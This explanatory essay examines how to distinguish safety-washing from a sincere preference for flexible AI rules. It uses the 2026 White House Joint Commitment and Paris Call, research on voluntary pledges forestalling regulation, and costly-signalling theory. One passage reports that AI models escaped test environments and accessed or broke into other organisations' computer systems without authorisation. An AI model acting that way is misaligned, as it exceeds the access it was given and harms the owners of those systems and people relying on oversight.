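# How to tell safety-washing from a sincere preference for flexible AI rules

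## Why the same actor may sign a pledge and oppose a law

Artificial intelligence companies and the governments that oversee them have made many public promises about safety, typically to test new models for dangerous abilities and to let outsiders check the results. Most are nonbinding commitments, meaning that breaking them carries no legal penalty. A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty that creates legal obligations. The same company or government often signs a nonbinding commitment and argues against a binding rule on the same subject. Critics see this as an attempt to get credit for safety without accepting the constraints it requires. The signatories usually reply that fixed law is the wrong instrument for a technology that changes every few months. Either account may be right about a given actor, and outsiders have to judge mostly by its conduct.

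### Two pledges from the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a document of fewer than 400 words at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (the Joint Commitment, for short).

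The substance is four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways.
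2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI; its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a keynote at the company's developer conference the same day. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

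New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the pledge has no legal force and no stated mechanism for holding companies liable if they break it. Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". The pledge's final paragraph says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

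Meta, one of the companies that signed the pledge, seems to have done much of the drafting. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Five anonymous people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he was the chief architect, and Meta declined to comment. Even if this account is accurate, it is hard to infer Meta's motive from it, because a company might write its own lenient terms either to head off a law or because it believes the industry understands its models better than Congress does.

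The September text set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). (The December list of companies has SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports have xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

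President Emmanuel Macron of France secured a second pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting on 9 November. It is much longer than the Joint Commitment, and governments signed it alongside companies. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and all signatories commit to share information about serious incidents.

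The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide because the Dutch government is a signatory. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

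CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call is weak. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk and lets each developer decide when outside evaluation is "appropriate".

Of the companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts. Microsoft signed only in Paris, while Google and Meta signed only in Washington. On 21 September, Canada, Germany and other countries, more than 20 in all, issued a call to make testing compulsory for the most advanced models and to have independent reviewers examine them. France did not sign that call, and seven weeks later it hosted a declaration with no penalties attached. This does not necessarily show that France opposes binding rules, because the European Union's AI Act already imposes them there, and a government may decline to sign a text for reasons unrelated to its main demand. The American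 case is clearer, because Trump hosted the Joint Commitment and, as Duball reports, continues to oppose federal legislation.

### Degrees of bindingness

Sorting texts into binding and nonbinding is a useful start, but it hides differences that matter when an actor supports one text and resists another. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed a finer scheme in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They had agreements between states in mind, but the scheme carries over to companies' promises with little change. It has three dimensions:

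- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule creates a legal duty, so that a breach has legal consequences.
- **Precision** is how exactly the wording fixes what a party must do.
- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties hand to someone else, such as a court or a regulator, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

The three dimensions are matters of degree and can vary independently. For example, a treaty may create a legal duty "to cooperate" while leaving each party free to decide what cooperation means. Abbott and Snidal call an arrangement hard law when it scores high on all three dimensions, and soft law when it is weaker on one or more.

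The Joint Commitment ranks near the bottom on obligation, and its precision is uneven. The December dates make it possible to check on 1 January 2027 whether a company has hired an auditor. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text leaves open who may do the assessing, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might, for instance, accept a narrow scope or review controls that it helped to design. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection holds regardless. The commitment involves almost no delegation, because although the auditor is external, the company hires it and it reports to a committee of the company's own board.

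The Paris Call is harder to classify. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. As written, this delegates oversight to public regulators, which the Joint Commitment does not do at all. But the clause matters only where a country already has such standards and an authority to apply them, and there the country's law would impose the duty even without the declaration. The Paris Call is also less precise than the Joint Commitment, which has December dates. Its signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating over incidents would help.

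The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also records its signatories' consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". That goes further than Washington's "may make sense to codify", although a company could sign it and still oppose every actual bill as unclear or unpredictable.

The same three dimensions apply to the laws that signatories oppose. A company might accept a legal duty to publish a safety policy and follow it, but object to a statute that prescribes the tests. Another might accept prescribed tests but object to the agency that would run them. "Opposes binding rules" can therefore describe different positions, and an actor that fights one bill may still accept other laws.

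Abbott and Snidal also argued that parties often choose soft law for its own advantages, not only because hard law failed to pass. It may be easier to negotiate, and under uncertainty it lets them learn and revise the terms before they bind themselves. This argument was made long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier models, so the AI industry did not invent it for its own convenience, though a particular company that uses it may or may not believe it.

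### Two explanations for one signature

Safety-washing means endorsing safety measures to gain reputation or avoid regulation, without intending the conduct they imply. The word follows "greenwashing", the practice of advertising environmental virtues that a product or company lacks. Intent is essential to the definition because nearly every company cares how it looks. A company that signs a pledge partly for its reputation but means to keep it is not safety-washing. Safety-washing is the deceptive form of reputational positioning, which means choosing a public stance for its effect on how others see and treat the actor. Anthropic's *Policy on AI Exponential*, an essay the company released with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, describes its proposals as "first steps to signal our seriousness". This is open reputational positioning, and it would be safety-washing only if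 Anthropic did not intend what the proposals imply.

Machine-learning researchers use "safetywashing", usually as one word, in a different sense, to mean presenting gains in a model's general capability as if they were progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) gave the word this sense and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise almost in step with general capability. A developer could then report "safer" models after only making them more capable. The problem lies in what the tests measure, and a company can make this mistake in good faith.

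The rival explanation is a principled preference for flexible rules, meaning a sincere belief that nonbinding or easily revised rules would now reduce harm better than fixed legal ones. Someone with this preference could still support a law later, or even some law today, such as a short statute under which an agency updates the technical details. Preferring flexible rules because they are cheaper does not count, since the aim must be to reduce harm.

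Some people outside the companies also take this side. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step. Others think the belief is wrong. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms of AI is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Even if the belief is wrong, companies can hold it sincerely, and sincerity is all that the definition requires.

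People who defend signing a pledge while opposing a law often give three reasons. The first is that the technology is too immature to regulate, because nobody can yet measure a model's dangerous properties well enough to base a legal standard on them. The second is that legal definitions will go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this worry some support when he remarked that advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles of the House's own AI task force. The third is that regulators cannot yet enforce such rules, which seems to be partly what Trump meant when he told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

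None of these reasons commits anyone to opposing every law. In its essay, Anthropic points out that regulators often lack the information they need. It also raises the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. The company published these doubts alongside a proposal for legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI, too, published in June 2026.

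An outside observer would expect both a safety-washer and an actor with a principled preference for flexible rules to sign a pledge and oppose a law. The safety-washer signs because the pledge demands little and looks good, and it opposes the law to avoid the burden of complying. The sincere actor signs because it believes in nonbinding commitments, and it opposes the law because it thinks the law would do less good. If nine in ten safety-washers and nine in ten sincere companies would have signed the Joint Commitment, learning that a company signed should not change one's estimate of its motive.

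The circumstances of the signing don't do much to separate safety-washing from sincerity either. The Joint Commitment followed a series of disclosures that AI models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Calls for regulation were growing. A safety-washer has most use for a pledge at such a time, if pledges do reduce the demand for laws, but a sincere company also has most reason to tighten its controls then. The executives' comments afterwards are no more useful as evidence. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the document "a start", although *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

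A missing signature is not a sign of bad faith either. A company may refuse to sign because it does not care about safety, because it thinks the text is too weak, or because it dislikes promising what it may not be able to deliver. Microsoft said no in September and yes in November, which several such reasons could explain.

Many actors probably have mixed motives. A large company employs safety researchers, lobbyists and salespeople, who want different things. On the day Brockman signed for OpenAI, the New York Times reported that executives there had disregarded safety concerns raised by their own staff, some months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Both the staff and the executives belonged to the signatory, and it isn't obvious whose intentions should count as OpenAI's. Governments can have mixed motives too. Trump has cited both the difficulty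 of inspecting models and a wish not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The first reason is about how well regulation would work, and the second is about growth. With such actors, it is more useful to ask how much of the promised conduct would survive without the reputational gain than to label them sincere or insincere. A company might keep the easy parts of a pledge out of conviction and the demanding parts only while journalists are watching.

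Some actors also oppose a law openly out of self-interest. A chipmaker that has signed no pledge suggesting otherwise might tell a legislature that mandatory testing would cut its sales. This is not safety-washing, because the chipmaker has misled nobody about its intentions. Nor does it show a principled preference for flexible rules, since the argument is about revenue rather than harm. The chipmaker's costs may be real, and legislators can weigh them against the harm that testing would prevent without guessing at anyone's sincerity. A state does much the same as the chipmaker when it rejects a treaty and says that it wants its companies to stay ahead of a rival's. Critics tend to lump such conduct together with safety-washing because the proposed rules may fail either way.

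## How voluntary pledges can hold off regulation

A pledge with no legal force can still be valuable to a company if it makes a law less likely. A company forestalls regulation when it reduces the demand for a law by acting voluntarily first. Researchers often call this "preemption", though in American law that word means a federal statute displacing state laws. Much of the research on forestalling concerns environmental policy.

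The mechanism has five steps:

1. A threat appears. Legislators start to discuss a law, perhaps after an accident, and companies expect it to be expensive.
2. The companies make a pledge that covers part of what the law would require.
3. Voters, activists and officials hear of the pledge and conclude that someone is dealing with the problem.
4. Demand for the law falls. Activists move on to other causes, and legislators see less to gain from a fight with the industry.
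5. The legislature drops the law, and the companies bear the cost of the pledge instead of the larger cost of complying.

Any of these steps can fail. For example, people may not believe the pledge, or they may believe it and want the law anyway.

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava 2022) expresses the third and fourth steps as a formula, R = R(P(L), M(L)). R is the public's demand for one more unit of regulation, and L is how much people think companies already regulate themselves. P is how effective people expect more regulation to be, and M is what they expect further action by companies to cost. When L rises, P falls because less of the problem seems to remain, and M rises because companies have presumably taken the cheap steps already. Both changes reduce R.

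L depends on perception, so a company can raise it without changing its conduct if people believe its claims. Most citizens cannot check those claims. Kolcava suggests they rely on shortcuts, such as asking whether protecting the environment would fit with the company's profits.

### When forestalling pays

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of when companies gain from regulating themselves to hold off a law. In the model, companies first choose how much to regulate themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, they and the companies compete to influence the policy.

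In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would be worth 100 to consumers, and organising to get it would cost them 30. If companies do nothing, consumers gain 70 by organising, so they organise. But if companies voluntarily make improvements worth slightly more than 70, the law would add less than 30, so organising is no longer worth the cost. The companies avoid both the remaining improvements and the cost of fighting the law.

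Companies gain most from forestalling regulation when organising is expensive for consumers, but not prohibitively so. If organising cost consumers only 5, companies would have to provide improvements worth 95 to stop them, which would save little. If it cost more than 100, companies would have no reason to act because there would be no threat.

In this example, forestalling the law doesn't harm the public. The law would have given consumers 100, but they would have spent 30 to get it, so they end up with about 70 either way. The companies are better off, or they would not have self-regulated. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. They also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

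The companies in the model act entirely out of self-interest, but they are not safety-washing, because they deliver what they offer. The reassuring result depends on this, since consumers who expect improvements worth 70 and get 10 have given up a law for very little. The result also does not cover people who would benefit from the law but have no part in the decision to organise, such as the foreign victims of a cyberattack.

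*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, presents a model that includes boycotts and follows the parties over time. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay might be tolerable for plastic packaging, but it is harder to accept for AI if models could become much more dangerous in that time.

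Governments sometimes broker pledges themselves, by offering technical help and good publicity to companies that reach certain goals. Economists had treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a more general model, in which these agreements may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes an environmental tax infeasible. In that case the pledge doesn't prevent a law, because none was coming. The Joint Commitment might be an example, since the president who hosted it opposes federal legislation. It could still reduce demand for state laws, or for a federal law under a later president.

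### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether modest pledges reduce the demand for laws. It used survey experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. One sample of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. A second came from an online climate change petition that the researchers co-sponsored. They later emailed 10,710 of its signers, and 1,722 clicked through.

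The survey asked whether the government should adopt a particular law. It then asked the same question again, supposing that all the companies in the industry had agreed to a voluntary step, and again supposing that only half of them had. The pledge came in a shallow and a deep version. Malhotra and colleagues, in the *Supporting Information* (2018) for the article, list six issues:

| Issue | Proposed law | Shallow pledge | Deep pledge |
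|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban sales in the US | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Car fuel efficiency | Require 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | Reach 40 miles per gallon | Reach 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban it | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides | Ban them | Train farmers in safe use | Also stop selling to farmers whose crops attract bees |
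| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban them | Use 30% recycled content | Use 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban them where birds are at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut bird deaths by 60% |

The researchers based the shallow pledges on existing law and industry practice. These pledges were not always trivial, since most makers of consumer goods used less than 10% recycled material in their packaging at the time, but all of them fell well short of the proposed law. A shallow pledge on cars, for instance, came close to what the rules for passenger cars already required on average.

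Relatively modest pledges made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An earlier working paper version (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" took part. The published wording is more cautious, so it is safer to conclude that a pledge by half an industry has a weaker effect than to conclude that it has none.

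It makes sense that membership matters. If half the tuna fleet carries on as before, a pledge by the other half leaves much of the problem in place, and a law may be the only way to reach the companies that refused. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), described self-regulation as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are trying to solve the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. That signal is less convincing when some companies are visibly not trying.

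An AI pledge that people doubt might reduce demand for regulation less than these results suggest, because the survey asked respondents to suppose that companies "take these steps", so they did not have to wonder whether the companies would keep their word. The fall in demand also doesn't mean that the companies fooled anyone. Someone might reasonably support a ban on tuna sales when the industry does nothing, and oppose it once the industry has closed 40% of the waters, because the ban would still put people out of work but would achieve less.

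### Does exposing a weak pledge bring back the demand for a law?

If pledges work by changing what people believe, a public accusation of greenwashing might undo the effect. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss people of voting age in late 2019. Some read about retailers' efforts to reduce disposable plastic, and others about car importers' efforts to sell cleaner vehicles.

The survey had three versions for each industry. A placebo group read a neutral description of a procedure in the Swiss parliament. A second group read about the companies' voluntary measures, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. A third group read the same text about voluntary measures and then a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article on retailers argued that the paper they were switching to was no better for the environment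 than plastic, and that companies' green claims were often "a bold lie".

Compared with the placebo, the accusation lowered agreement that the voluntary measures were effective by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It raised agreement that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest by 0.48 points.

But the accusation barely changed what people wanted the government to do. Compared with the placebo, it had no significant effect on support for mandatory reporting or for laws to cut the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars. Compared with the text on voluntary measures alone, it raised support for mandatory reporting by only 0.16 points, significant only at the 10% level. Support for mandatory reporting rose most clearly among people who read about car importers, by 0.27 points.

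Kolcava offers several explanations. Support for regulating plastic was already high (5.1 out of 7 in the placebo group), so it had less room to rise. The accusation against retailers also made people assign more responsibility to consumers, so some may have decided to change their own shopping rather than ask for a law. And people who have followed a public debate for years may have settled views that one article won't change.

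The experiment also fits poorly with the theory of forestalling because the text about voluntary measures did not, on average, significantly reduce support for regulation. People who read it rated the companies' efforts as stronger, but they didn't rate the measures as more effective, so the mechanism seems to have failed at the third step. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. For mandatory reporting by retailers, the data are compatible with a fall in support of almost half a point.

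The average also hides differences by political and environmental views. Left-leaning respondents and those with strong environmental views did become less supportive of government intervention after reading about the voluntary measures, and the accusation did not raise their support above the placebo level. Right-leaning respondents tended to become more supportive after reading about the measures, and the accusation increased their support for regulation. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, so these patterns are only suggestive, but they make the Swiss results easier to reconcile with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who chose groups that demand environmental regulation.

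Together, the experiments suggest that a pledge can weaken demand for a law among the people most likely to press for one. It is less clear whether pledges sway the general public, or whether exposing a weak pledge does much to help the law. Kolcava also points out that a change in opinion can hold off regulation only if legislators respond to it, and his experiment did not test whether they do.

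### From ethics-washing to "anti-regulatory AI"

The public already wants AI regulated but doesn't strongly prefer that governments do it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preference for government authority over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large. They had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace, and Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation.

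This means a pledge could forestall a law, because many people who want someone to control AI might accept companies doing it. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect opinions to change as people experience the technology's effects, so attitudes to AI may be easier to shift than Swiss attitudes to plastic. But they didn't tell respondents about a pledge, so their experiment can't show whether one would reduce demand for a law. To test that, researchers could show the Joint Commitment to a random half of their respondents, then ask everyone about a specific bill. They could also vary the number of developers they say have signed.

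Before most people had heard of frontier models, critics were accusing technology companies of "ethics-washing", which means adopting ethical principles to escape regulation. Ben Wagner is one of the scholars associated with this critique. Elettra Bietti replied in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that people can use the charge too freely. If every ethics programme counts as washing, the term no longer distinguishes a company that follows its ethicists' advice from one that ignores it.

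In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) say they think the industry is using the science of AI safety to steer attention away from strict rules and towards self-governance. They cite Rodrigo Ochigame's argument that the field of "ethical AI" was an earlier attempt to do the same. In their account, companies responded to a string of scandals in 2018, and to growing talk of regulation, by turning the discussion to voluntary principles and technical fixes.

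Yew and Judge take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished two ways in which companies reduce the burden of law. Mechanisms of avoidance reduce the burden of existing laws, for instance when a company designs a product so that a law does not cover it. Yew and Judge place encryption and synthetic data in this group. Mechanisms of change influence what future laws require, and here they place open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques.

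Evaluations are the most relevant example. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks depend on evaluations, which the companies present as rigorous. Yet when governments propose laws, the same companies stress how young the science is. In a 2024 letter on California's bill SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which evaluations are treated as reliable enough to justify voluntary commitments, but always need more research before anyone makes them binding.

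The two positions may be consistent, because a test can be good enough for a company to base a revisable policy on without being good enough to decide whether someone has broken the law. Still, holding both positions would suit a company that wanted to put off legislation indefinitely.

Yew and Judge also worry about public institutes that test models. The UK's AI Security Institute often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. An institute like this could reassure the public about private self-regulation without giving anyone a way to check it. The third step of the mechanism would then happen with a government's help.

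The paper documents what companies said and asked for. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought open-source exceptions to SB 1047. These examples are good evidence that companies used the language of innovation and responsibility to seek lighter rules. They don't show that this language influenced the rules, because the EU might have exempted open-source software without Google's request.

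Yew and Judge also make the broader argument that safety evaluations and frameworks hold off binding rules, but they did not measure any effect on legislation or public opinion. They say the techniques are not necessarily ineffective and that companies may be describing them accurately. A framework that a company follows faithfully could hold off regulation as well as one that it ignores. So even if Yew and Judge are right, their argument would show that AI companies forestall regulation, but not that they are safety-washing.

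### What forestalling predicts

A company that wants to forestall a law can be expected to make pledges when legislators threaten to act, and to promise more as the threat grows. A sincere company may well act at the same time, so the two should be easier to tell apart after the threat has passed. Once a bill has failed, a company that only wanted to stop it has little reason to keep paying for safeguards, but a sincere company still has a reason because the danger that worried it remains.

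Both kinds of company should also want wide membership. Malhotra and colleagues' results explain why this would matter to a company trying to forestall a law. A sincere company has a different reason to want it, because careful testing takes time and a competitor that skips it can release its model sooner. Their preferences should diverge when a competitor demands weaker terms as a condition of joining. The forestalling company should usually accept, since Kolcava reads the research as showing that even shallow commitments can work if the industry sticks together. The sincere company should sometimes prefer a stricter pledge with fewer members, though outsiders rarely see these negotiations.

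Pledges meant to hold off regulation are also likely to be vague, because vague terms commit a company to less. But the shallow pledges in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments were specific, with figures that anyone could check, so the experiments don't show that vague pledges work as well. A sincere company may also be vague if it does not yet know what standard to set, but it has less excuse for leaving out details it could easily decide, such as when it will publish its test results.

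Opposition to any rule that would make the pledge enforceable is probably the best evidence of safety-washing of the four. A bill could, for instance, require each developer to follow its published safety policy but let it revise that policy openly, which would avoid most of the problems with rigid rules. A company that intends to keep its promises would have little to lose, since the penalties would fall on companies that break theirs. A sincere company could still object, for example because it expects penalties to make everyone publish less ambitious policies, so opposition is not proof of safety-washing. Support for the bill doesn't rule out an attempt to hold off regulation either, because a company that means to keep a modest pledge may hope that a modest law will prevent a stricter one.

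Kolcava recommends something similar for environmental policy. Governments would set ambitious targets and deadlines, and commit in advance to binding rules if voluntary measures miss them. A company that expects to meet the target should find this fairly easy to accept, though it may still dispute the target itself.

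## When conduct reveals motive and when it does not

A company that intends to keep its safety pledge and one that doesn't can describe their intentions in the same words. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find acts that would hurt one of them more than the other. Economists developed the theory of such acts in the 1970s for markets in which sellers know more than buyers, and political scientists later applied it to states that threaten each other with war.

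### Why statements alone reveal little

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for MIT students, that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information. The listener ignores what the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one message to another. In some games every equilibrium is of this kind, for example when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is.

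Lobbying against a bill often does not reveal motive, since sincere and insincere opponents will both tell legislators that the bill would do more harm than good.

Talk can be informative when the two sides share some interests. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that informal talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. For example, if a regulator has already decided to require one of two tests, and both would cost a developer the same, the developer has little reason to lie about which one works better.

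A pledge to behave well is harder to interpret, because an insincere company gains from being believed. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that ethical statements by AI developers signal ethical intent only if the developers who make them reliably behave better than those who don't.

### The separating condition

A costly signal is an act that reveals motive because it would cost an insincere actor more than it gains. Let B be the benefit of being believed, such as goodwill or lighter regulation. Let c₁ be what the act costs a sincere actor, and c₂ what it costs an insincere one. The act separates the two when

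c₁ < B < c₂

If B is between the two costs, only the sincere actor gains by performing the act, so an observer who sees it can infer sincerity. If B is larger than both costs, both actors perform the act, and if it is smaller than both, neither does. In either case, the observer learns nothing.

It isn't enough for an act to be expensive. A $5 million donation to a safety charity costs every donor $5 million, so if being believed is worth $10 million, an insincere company will donate too. (The donation could still separate the two if the sincere company valued being believed much more.)

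*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article about hiring and investment, applies the same logic to people who want to show their expertise. It argues that their signals are credible insofar as they take differing amounts of knowledge and effort to produce, and that generative AI dramatically reduces the knowledge and effort needed. A long, well-written safety policy is now weaker evidence that a company employs people who understand the subject.

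Signing the Joint Commitment fails the separating condition. The act itself required almost nothing of each company. The larger burden comes later, from complying, and only a company that keeps its word bears it. An insincere signatory loses something only if someone catches it. Where nobody checks, signing is therefore less of a burden for the insincere company than for the sincere one, which is the reverse of what a good signal requires.

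Accepting an outside inspector may meet the condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a company and that an inspection costs 3 in staff time and the risk of leaks. A sincere company gains 7, so it accepts. An insincere company would lose another 15 if exposed. If the inspector has an 80% chance of finding the broken promises, the expected cost is 3 + 12 = 15, so the insincere company refuses. If the inspector is lenient and has only a 10% chance of finding them, the expected cost is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the insincere company accepts too.

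The terms of an inspection matter more than a company's agreement to it. The inspector needs access to the relevant models and records, and someone outside the company has to learn the result. The Joint Commitment's auditors, who report to the company's own board, may not meet this standard.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, is a research centre at Georgetown University. Its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, describes four kinds of costly signal that governments and companies can send about AI. The scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek. As Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains, the kinds differ in when the actor pays and in whether the cost depends on what the actor does next. The examples here are CSET's:

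| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only an actor that breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: an actor that keeps the promise recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

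Any public pledge constrains a company a little, because breaking it could be embarrassing. How much depends on whether people would notice a breach and object to it. The Joint Commitment's deadlines make a breach easier to notice. For states, it may be harder to ensure that people would object. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

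Sunk costs are weaker evidence of motive than they look. A testing facility shows that a company had the money and chose to spend it, but an insincere company could build the same facility and ignore its test results.

Instalment costs have a different weakness, because the actor may stop incurring them. A developer could let outsiders verify its systems this year and shut them out next year. Quek points out that such a signal may need tied hands to support it, for example a contract with a penalty for cancelling. Early on, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. *Decoding Intentions* counted this as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking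 abilities. Both decisions probably cost the company money, but the news that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, so the net cost is hard to estimate.

Reducible costs come closest to the separating condition because how much the actor gets back depends on its later conduct. Quek's example is someone who packs their bags before threatening to move out. The packing is wasted effort unless they leave. Similarly, a developer that means to inspect its models before release will get full use out of interpretability research, while one that doesn't will waste much of the money. The difference shrinks if the research also improves the product, since the insincere developer then recovers its costs through sales.

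### Which signals do people believe?

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". A separate experiment covered each kind of cost. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

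| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

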